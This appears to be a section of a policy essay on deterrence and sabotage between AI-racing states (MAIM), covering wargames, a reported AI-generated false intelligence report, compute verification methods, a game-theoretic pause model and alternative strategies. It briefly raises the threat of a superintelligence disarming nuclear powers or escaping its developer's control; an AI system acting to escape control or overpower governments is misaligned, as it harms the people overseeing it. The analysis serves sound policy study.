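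The defender could also keep adapting its defenses. It could add decoys, isolate its command systems more strictly from outside networks, or move its forces by secret coin toss, which no amount of intelligence could predict. If AI made submarines easy to find in the oceans, the United States, Russia and China could put some in Lake Superior, Lake Baikal and Lake Qinghai, a suggestion Fearon credits to Andrew Lim. A near-perfect missile shield would encourage rivals to find other ways to deliver nuclear weapons.

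Fearon compares conflict before nuclear weapons to a wrestling match, which the stronger side usually wins. A crisis between nuclear powers is more like an auction, in which each side bids by accepting a greater risk of nuclear war. The side that cares more can outbid a stronger opponent. This should reassure a state losing the AI race, since it could still resist demands that threatened its survival. But it also suggests that a dispute over sabotage might escalate, because if both governments believed their survival depended on the project, both would have reason to keep accepting more risk.

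He mostly acknowledges the limits of his argument. AI might help a state seize less vital territory, and he considers how it could help China disable American forces at the start of an attack on Taiwan. Even a modest improvement in the chances of a successful first strike could make both sides more nervous in a crisis. He also says he has no considered view on the threat from AI systems that act on their own. This matters because Hendrycks and colleagues think a rival would attack for fear that the leader might lose control of its AI, and a superintelligence may not be deterred by threats to cities as a government can be.

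Rendall and colleagues object that a threat can be hard to conceive of without being improbable. They suggest that people guessing whether superintelligence could disarm a nuclear power may be like gorillas wondering how humans might defeat them. Fearon answers that if we may assume AI has any power that physics allows, no policy can be shown to help, and the only rational course would be to destroy all AI work at once. Both points seem right. Fearon shows that an effortless victory over a prepared nuclear power is unlikely for any AI whose abilities we can describe, but he cannot rule out abilities that nobody has thought of.

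### What leaders believe

Mueller accepts that leaders may act on mistaken beliefs. He writes that the actual pace of progress towards AGI matters less for deterrence than the pace decision-makers expect. He therefore advises the leading country not to exaggerate AGI's military power, but admits that the American government has less influence over such beliefs than companies seeking investment.

He is nevertheless fairly optimistic that deterrence would hold. Wars between states are rare, leaders usually avoid gambles they recognise as large, and the damage from a war between great powers is obvious. He worries more about small covert attacks, because they seem to risk little but can escalate. Desperate leaders could also abandon caution, as Japan's did in 1941.

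Zachary Burdette and Hiwot Demelash examined the risk of preventive attack in a 2025 RAND working paper. Rendall and colleagues cite it to support their view that a state would hardly go to war to stop a nuclear-armed rival from doing something apparently harmless. Mueller cites it for the less discussed danger that a country that had already developed AGI might attack others to preserve its lead. Burdette and Mueller also wrote an article with two colleagues for the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, titled *Six Ways AI Could Cause the Next Big War, and Why It Probably Won't*.

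Public evidence suggests that China feels little urgency. Mazarr writes that, according to most reports, Chinese experts do not expect a sudden and profound strategic disadvantage. They expect a gradual competition in which using AI widely matters as much as having the best model, and freely available Chinese models could win lasting influence abroad. Rendall and colleagues likewise find that China does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence. Mueller suggests that Chinese leaders may also feel less urgency because they doubt that Washington could control and use an AGI built by a private American company.

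This evidence is second-hand, and experts who publish their views may not know what Xi Jinping thinks. Mazarr also wrote before METR found that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before, which could have changed some minds. If the reports are accurate, they suggest that war is less likely, but also that MAIM is less likely to work. A government that doesn't see disaster approaching has little reason to attack, and so little reason to make a convincing threat.

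In 2017 Vladimir Putin told students that whoever led in AI would become the ruler of the world. That does not show that he would attack a foreign data centre, and Russia's past behaviour suggests that it might instead strengthen its ability to retaliate. After the United States left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, Russia feared that American missile defences might weaken its deterrent. As Fearon recounts, this fear seems to have contributed to its work on new weapons that could avoid such defences, including a nuclear-powered torpedo called Poseidon. But Russia had many years to respond, and a government that expected to be overtaken within months might not think it had time to do the same.

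### What players do in exercises

Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* describes Intelligence Rising, a simulation game that academics have been developing since 2019. Players usually form four teams, which represent AI companies and governments such as those of the United States and China. The developers report that governments that see themselves as falling behind sometimes use military force to stop the leader from deploying "radically transformative AI", and they have grown more concerned about this over the years. The games also suggest that disrupting chip supplies slows AI without stopping it, and makes relations between the players less stable.

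The result supports the idea that a losing state might attack, but "sometimes" is too vague to establish how likely an attack is. Players compress years of politics into one afternoon, which leaves little time for diplomacy, and they face no real consequences for choosing badly. The game's designers decide how powerful AI becomes and what an attack can achieve. Axios also reports that the course of the race depends heavily on who holds power in the United States, so different players might have produced a different pattern.

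David Abecassis describes tabletop exercises that start from AI 2027, a published scenario of rapid AI progress. In some of them, players used military strikes as well as secret sabotage, so the option of covert attacks did not reliably prevent open force. The sample is too small to show how often sabotage leads to military strikes.

Smith and colleagues deliberately left China's role uncertain in RAND's exercise on rogue AI agents. Such uncertainty could also cause escalation in a real crisis. Leaders might have to act before they knew who was responsible, and mobilising against the wrong country could start a confrontation.

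### A false report about a Chinese ship

A mistaken report can bring a government close to using force, as happened in the United States in 2026. According to *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, CNN, 2026), a report that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components of a nuclear weapons programme circulated across the American military that spring, during the war with Iran.

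*AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports* (Schuler, 2026) summarises how the mistake happened. An analyst at US Special Operations Command asked an AI chatbot about intelligence related to the ship's cargo list. The chatbot combined public information with classified intercepts and misidentified the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to turn the result into a standard intelligence report, and the familiar format apparently made it look like ordinary, reliable work.

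Officials looked more closely at the evidence and stopped the operation while armed personnel were preparing to board the ship and military aircraft were already in the air. One of CNN's sources called the report "entirely false" and said it "almost started a war". CNN could not establish what the ship was really carrying. Its account relies on four unnamed people, and Schuler notes that the Pentagon did not respond to CNN's questions.

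The source may have overstated how close war was. In 1993 the United States accused another Chinese ship, the *Yinhe*, of carrying ingredients for chemical weapons to Iran. American forces followed it for weeks, until China agreed to an inspection in a Saudi port. Inspectors found none. China was furious and the United States refused to apologise, but neither side fired a shot. Armed Americans boarding a Chinese ship without permission in 2026 would have been more dangerous, particularly in the middle of a war, but China would still have had many ways to respond without fighting.

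Biddle (2026) argues in *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War* that ordinary military use of AI deserves more alarm than speculation about rogue systems. For MAIM, the most relevant detail is that officials had time to check, because they believed they were dealing with a shipment and could have followed the ship for another day. A government that thought its rival was weeks from superintelligence would feel more pressure to act on its first report, and AI tools could supply such reports faster than analysts could verify them.

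The two ships also differed from a data centre in that a search could have settled the question. Inspectors cleared the *Yinhe* by examining its containers. An intelligence officer who wrongly suspected a Chinese laboratory of automating its research would have no such simple test, and the laboratory might be unable to prove its innocence even if it wanted to.

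## Could inspections or mutual restraint be more stable than threats?

Abecassis's objection that MAIM is circular still needs an answer. He argues that the threat of sabotage is supposed to make rivals accept inspections, but without inspections a government cannot tell when to carry out the threat. He writes in the MIRI essay that even if a government got around this problem with broader threats, the resulting openness would need the closest scrutiny before anyone could trust it.

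Hendrycks and Khoja answer that deterrence can start with what each country can already do alone and grow into a system of international verification. Spies would give each side a rough picture of the other's work, enough to support a vague threat. If the threat persuaded both sides to accept some inspections, they could then agree on more precise red lines.

This could work if the early threats concerned something outsiders can already observe. For example, a foreign government knows whether the owner of a large data centre has turned its inspectors away, and it could make that refusal the red line. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) note in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* that in nuclear non-proliferation, governments can presume a violation when a country refuses to cooperate. The plan is therefore not strictly circular, but it requires a government to risk conflict over a refused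 inspection, and an innocent country may have good reasons to refuse.

### What inspectors could check

Baker and colleagues divide verification into two tasks: confirming that a country's declared AI work is what it claims to be, and confirming that the country is not doing other AI work in secret. They consider only work that uses thousands of AI chips for several months. Drawing on 18 expert interviews, they describe six approaches, each of which could in principle verify compliance on its own.

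| Approach | What it could show | How ready it is |
|---|---|---|
| Security features inside AI chips | What a chip has been running, in the most detail | Some versions are common, but a rival may not trust the chip's maker |
| Devices that intercept data passing between chips | Whether a group of chips did only the declared work | Some could work with existing chips; the strongest need redesigned hardware |
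| Power meters and similar sensors, with spot checks that repeat some of the work | Whether the declared work accounts for all the computing | Technical problems remain, and the checks need separate computers that both sides trust |
| Whistleblower programmes | Violations of any kind | Nearly ready, but only as good as the staff's willingness to talk |
| Interviews with staff | Inconsistencies in a false account | Nearly ready, but some people lie well |
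| National intelligence | Hidden sites and false declarations | In use now, but third parties cannot easily check the findings |

The approaches that are nearly ready depend on people, and nobody knows how well they would work against a determined government. Baker and colleagues think a country could probably get around the technical approaches until researchers make substantial progress. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) sorts 20 mechanisms by feasibility and reaches a similar conclusion. The mechanisms most needed for a treaty are still in research and development. They include meters that count a chip's operations, proof of how a developer trained a model, and hardware off-switches.

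Researchers have begun small-scale experiments in verifying how AI chips are used. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) reports measurements of the electrical current drawn by a single Nvidia H200 chip while it trained models, ran them and did unrelated work. In some tests the researcher hid training inside work declared as serving customers, as a cheating laboratory might. A large data centre, however, has hundreds of thousands of chips. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a way to collect raw evidence of how a group of chips is being used, and describes AI verification as a field that has only recently emerged.

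Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, argue that physical inspections of data centres can often replace verification tools that do not exist yet. They therefore remain hopeful that governments could verify an ambitious agreement if they badly wanted one, though governments might not grant inspectors the access they need. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a survey of ways to verify and enforce limits on AI chips, assesses only technical feasibility. It sets aside legal, commercial and sovereignty problems, which could easily delay an agreement longer than the engineering.

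A perfectly verified rule might also miss the danger. Many proposals would limit training, but automated AI research also relies on running finished models. To rule out such research, inspectors would have to know what those models were working on, which a company would be much more reluctant to reveal.

### Why an innocent state might refuse

In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) ask why states so often refuse to let their rivals inspect them. They think the usual explanation for the scarcity of arms control, fear of cheating, is incomplete because a state can always prove its honesty by allowing inspections.

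In their model, one state may arm in secret while the other watches and can respond with an arms race or an attack. An agreement can work only if monitoring is likely enough to reveal cheating and doesn't give the monitoring state too large a military advantage. More openness makes cheating easier to detect but increases that advantage, since an inspector who confirms that a base has no banned weapons also learns how to attack it. Sometimes no level of openness meets both conditions, and the states arm even though they would both prefer a deal.

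Iraq obstructed the most intrusive UN inspections after the Gulf War. Coe and Vaynman argue that it did so because it expected the United States to use what inspectors learned to help overthrow Saddam Hussein, not because it had weapons to hide. Inspectors could therefore never fully reassure the outside world, which contributed to the 2003 invasion. A government could similarly be wrong to treat a closed data centre as proof of a bid for dominance.

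Between the world wars, Britain resisted inspections that might have exposed its military weaknesses, while France would not accept arms limits without inspections. The most successful agreement of the period covered only large warships, which navies could count through espionage. Most Cold War agreements also covered weapons that each superpower could monitor from outside the other's territory.

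The nearest equivalent for AI is probably the kind of limit on very large data centres that Abecassis favours, since satellites could check it without exposing anyone's secrets.

More detailed inspections would be especially risky for the inspected country under MAIM, because its rival has announced that it is willing to attack. Inspectors who showed that most of the country's data centres were harmless would also show the rival which one mattered most. A supporter could reply that states are already supposed to leave their projects exposed under MAIM. This partly answers the concern if inspections expose both countries equally, but the country with more to lose would still have reason to refuse them.

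In the volume by Kreps and colleagues, Vaynman and Volpe reject proposals for an AI version of the IAEA for much the same reason. They instead suggest "AI cartels", in which leading states and companies would agree on standards that make military AI recognisable. Companies might join to win government business or avoid exclusion from valuable markets. Such cartels could make some weapons easier to limit, but they would not restrain a commercial race to superintelligence.

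Their pessimism may be too strong if verification technology improves. Baker and colleagues want devices that confirm compliance without revealing the model, its data or its code. Foreign governments can already find the largest data centres, so such a device would protect most of what an inspection now threatens to expose. Until somebody builds one that both sides trust, there will still be a severe trade-off between checking compliance and protecting secrets.

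### How long could a pause last?

Suppose the United States and China overcame these problems and agreed to pause. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has proposed that they halt frontier development in 2035, when AI matches the best human experts, and resume in 2040. Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, asks how long such a pause could last if each government would stay in it only while that served its interest. New chips keep arriving during a pause, so a country that waits longer before secretly resuming has more compute and needs less time to succeed once it does.

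In Gan's baseline, one country is six months behind the other, and compute doubles every six months. At first, the follower gets about 81% of its progress from ideas that spread from the leader. It has less to copy as the gap narrows, so it would need 12 months to catch up with a leader that had paused. If it began cheating a year into the pause, it would need only 8.6 months.

The result also depends on what each country has to gain. Gan gives each a payoff of 2.5 if both pause and 1.0 if both race. A country that cheats while its rival keeps waiting gets 3.2, and the rival gets 0.6. If monitors discover the cheating in time, the rival resumes development and both get 1.0. Let p be the chance of timely discovery. Cheating is then worth

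3.2 − 2.2p,

which is no better than the 2.5 from pausing once p reaches 0.7/2.2, or about 32%.

That chance depends on how intensively the countries monitor each other and how long they have. If cheating would come to light m times a month on average, and there are w months in which to respond, then

p = 1 − e^(−mw),

where e is about 2.718. A 32% chance requires mw to be about 0.383. Monitoring costs each country 27m, and a pause is worth 1.5 more than a race, so neither will pay for an m above 1.5/27, or about 0.056. The response window must therefore be at least 0.383/0.056, which comes to 6.89 months before rounding. The follower's catch-up time falls to that level at month 18.9. From then on, enough monitoring to deter cheating would cost more than the pause is worth.

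| Months into the pause | Follower's catch-up time in months | Cost of enough monitoring | Value of pausing after that cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 0.86 | 1.64 |
| 6 | 10.3 | 1.01 | 1.49 |
| 12 | 8.6 | 1.20 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.1 | 1.46 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.7 | 1.80 | 0.70 |

Racing is worth 1.0, so both countries would reject the last arrangement in the table even though the monitoring would still work.

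The dates depend on invented values. Gan values survival at 1 and control of the future at 4, and writes that neither number is based on evidence. The countries split control equally unless one breaks out. He also assumes that the chance of catastrophe is 10% if both pause, 20% if one advances and 40% if both race, and that racing lowers a country's payoff by 0.8 and pausing by 0.2. He assumes that there are no false alarms about cheating by the follower, and that the leader can respond at once when it is detected. If the leader cheats, he assumes the follower has 12 months to respond, however long the pause has lasted.

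The date depends heavily on these assumptions. Halving the cost of monitoring extends cooperation to month 31.8. After that, a planned 36-month pause would end before a cheating follower could catch up, and the model no longer applies. Doubling the cost rules out a pause from the start. If the leader needs two months to restart its programme, cooperation lasts until month 10.9. If both countries also commit to the same safety research, and can verify it, cooperation lasts until month 25.5 because the pause is more valuable.

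Closely matched rivals are harder to keep in an agreement. A follower that was six months behind but had as much compute as the leader would catch up in 4.4 months, which is too fast for any pause at the baseline cost of monitoring. If monitoring cost half as much, the countries would need only 3.45 months to respond, so they could at least begin a pause. Whether the United States and China could pause at all might so depend on making monitoring cheaper.

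Even successful deterrence in this model leaves a government quite exposed. The chance of timely discovery is only 32%, so a country that cheated anyway would succeed 68% of the time. Reducing the cheater's chance of success to 10% at the start of the pause would take about six times as much monitoring, more than three times what either country would pay. A government that did not trust its rival to calculate as the model assumes would probably want the extra protection.

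The model also leaves out the security risk that Coe and Vaynman describe. At month 18, pausing is worth only 0.044 more than racing. If inspections made an attack that wiped out the pause's whole value even two percentage points more likely, that advantage would be gone.

Sabotage could make such a pause last longer. In Gan's model, the only response to cheating is to resume development, which leaves the cheating country with a payoff of 1.0. If the rival could sabotage the cheater's project and reduce that payoff to zero, the chance of discovery needed to deter cheating would fall to about 22%, and the pause could last past month 30. If sabotage worked only half the time, the pause could last until about month 25. These figures ignore the risk that sabotage leads to war, but they support Hendrycks and Khoja's view that threats and inspections can strengthen each other.

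Sabotage might also help when a race would be too dangerous to resume. Gan also considers the much higher risks in the AI Futures Project's scenario, where a race begun at the start of the pause carries an 80% chance of catastrophe. The leader would then rather keep waiting than respond to cheating by racing, so its threat to resume is not credible. After 6.1 months of safety research, the threat becomes credible, and cooperation is possible only from then until month 10.4. A leader that could stop the cheating project through sabotage, without joining a race, would not face this problem.

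### What the other strategies offer

Most alternatives to MAIM aim to prevent a war over AI without slowing AI. In his chapter of the same RAND volume, Karl Mueller groups ways to discourage attacks on AI projects into three approaches. Under "protect and preempt", a state makes its projects hard to damage and may destroy a rival's means of attack before the rival can use them. Under "threaten and respond", it promises to retaliate. Under "reassure and reward", it makes peace more attractive, for example by sharing technology or being open about its plans.

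A government would probably combine all three, but they can conflict. It cannot protect its AI projects as fully as possible and also leave them exposed to reassure a rival. Sharing technology might make the rival less suspicious but better at attacking. Mueller suggests that rewards may be more useful to the United States with other countries than with China, at least in the near term, though he warns against assuming that the present hostility is permanent.

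Mazarr calls his alternative "Resilient Equilibrium". The United States and China would formally promise not to attack each other's AI programmes, watch each other closely, and keep investing so that neither fell decisively behind. Above all, they would prepare their societies to withstand AI-enabled attacks and accidents. He accepts that the promises alone would not be enough. The strategy makes most sense if superintelligence arrives gradually, as he expects, because countries can then adapt to each new danger. If automated research suddenly put one country far ahead, the other might not be resilient enough to protect itself.

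The Rideout strategy of Frelinger and Mueller likewise aims to avoid disaster whatever course the race takes. It calls for making the AI industry more resilient and developing new ways to counter a rival's AI-enabled weapons, without trying to win the race or slow it. The strategy requires less trust than Mazarr's promises, but a rival might struggle to tell preparations to counter its weapons from preparations to attack.

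*Demonstrating Restraint* addresses the fear behind MAIM most directly. It examines how the United States could convince other countries that it would not threaten their survival even if it became able to. Promises made today may mean little after a huge shift in power, because the penalty for breaking them could look large now but be trivial compared with the gains from domination. Governments also change, so a sincere promise by one president may not bind the next.

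The paper's suggestions include public commitments, limits on the government's war powers, and instructions to AI systems to respect other countries' sovereignty. More speculative measures would make domination difficult or impossible even for a government that wanted it. The paper concedes that reassuring a rival is very hard if it is certain the United States will gain overwhelming power, but argues that real governments will be much less certain.

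Suppose China thinks there is a 50% chance that a decisive advantage is possible, a 60% chance that the United States would get it, and a 50% chance that the United States would then use it to destroy China's independence. The combined danger is 15%. If American restraint halves the last probability, the danger falls to 7.5%, which may be low enough to make a war look worse than waiting. If China were certain of the first two, the same restraint would only reduce the danger from 50% to 25%.

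Of these proposals, only the agreement drafted at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute would stop the race. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes that a coalition led by the United States and China ban new training runs that use more than 10^24 calculations. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 would need the coalition's approval and monitoring. The ban would prohibit training another model on the scale of DeepSeek's R1, which took about 4 × 10^24 calculations.

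Anyone whose chips together had more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100s would have to keep them in a monitored facility. An H100 can do roughly 10^15 calculations a second, so 16 of them running at half speed would take about four years to reach the banned amount of computation. If inspectors could not tell whether the owners of a larger group of chips were following the rules, the owners would have to switch the chips off.

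The agreement's most unusual demand is that it would also restrict AI research. Scher and colleagues estimate that better methods reduce the computing needed for a given level of ability by two-thirds each year, so after three years a training run at the limit could achieve what once took 27 times as much computing. They also warn that once somebody has trained an AI that can do much of AI research, governments would have to control how people run it as well as how they train its successors. Progress in 2026 has brought that harder problem closer.

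The table compares the strategies. Its judgements are necessarily rough, because no government has tried any of them.

| Strategy | Credibility | Escalation risk | Would it slow the race? | What stands behind it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mueller: protect and preempt | Good for visible defences | High if it includes striking first | Slightly, through the cost of protection | Defences, possibly force |
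| Mueller: threaten and respond | Good against large attacks, poor against anonymous ones | High if a threat fails | No | Force or other punishment |
| Mueller: reassure and reward | Poor while distrust is high | Low | Only if the reward is for slowing down | Benefits a state can withdraw |
| Mazarr | Moderate, since resilience does not depend on promises | Low if progress is gradual | No | The ability to retaliate |
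| Frelinger and Mueller | Fairly good, since it needs little trust | Moderate | No | Resilience and military countermeasures |
| *Demonstrating Restraint* | Better if rivals doubt that domination is possible | Low | No | Reputation, law and technical limits |
| Scher and colleagues | Depends on inspections | Low among members, high against a state that refuses | Yes | Sanctions, then disruption |

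The agreement still includes something like MAIM's threat as a last resort. Its members would first use diplomacy and economic sanctions against a country that pursued superintelligence, and could then act to disrupt the project. Abecassis helped write the agreement despite his criticism of MAIM. The two positions are consistent because, under the agreement, members would know the limits, inspectors would check compliance, and a coalition would enforce it, so a state would be less likely to attack based on a guess. But a country that never signed would face much the same coercion as under MAIM.

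Scher and colleagues accept that governments do not yet have the political will for their plan, and suggest starting with confidence-building and transparency. They estimate that if the United States paused without China, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in only about six months. When Vice President JD Vance was asked about pausing dangerous AI development, he said he did not know, because China might not pause too (quoted in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*).

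### American and Chinese talks in late 2026

The United States and China had begun to talk about AI by late 2026, but their public commitments were modest. After a summit in September, the United States announced a regular dialogue with China on AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents, according to Axios' *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). The players in RAND's exercise on rogue AI wanted something similar to this channel.

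Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Catherine Thorbecke (2026), in *The AI arms race has a new front*, reports that Trump said they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details, while China said in its account that the two countries should keep AI under human control. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the leaders had also agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026) notes that no written statement released after the talks included this agreement.

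None of these reported commitments limits training or compute, or lets one country's inspectors into the other's data centres. The United States also tightened restrictions on Chinese access to advanced chips that month, so the two governments were negotiating while still trying to get ahead of each other.

Domestic politics might create an opening for an agreement. In a 2026 book on arms control, Vaynman argues that uncertainty from events such as a change of leadership can lead rivals to agree. Rivals that already had informal understandings tend to choose light monitoring, while those that expected deception take a calculated risk by agreeing to intensive verification. The United States and China look more like rivals that expect deception, but the equipment for intensive verification of AI is not ready.
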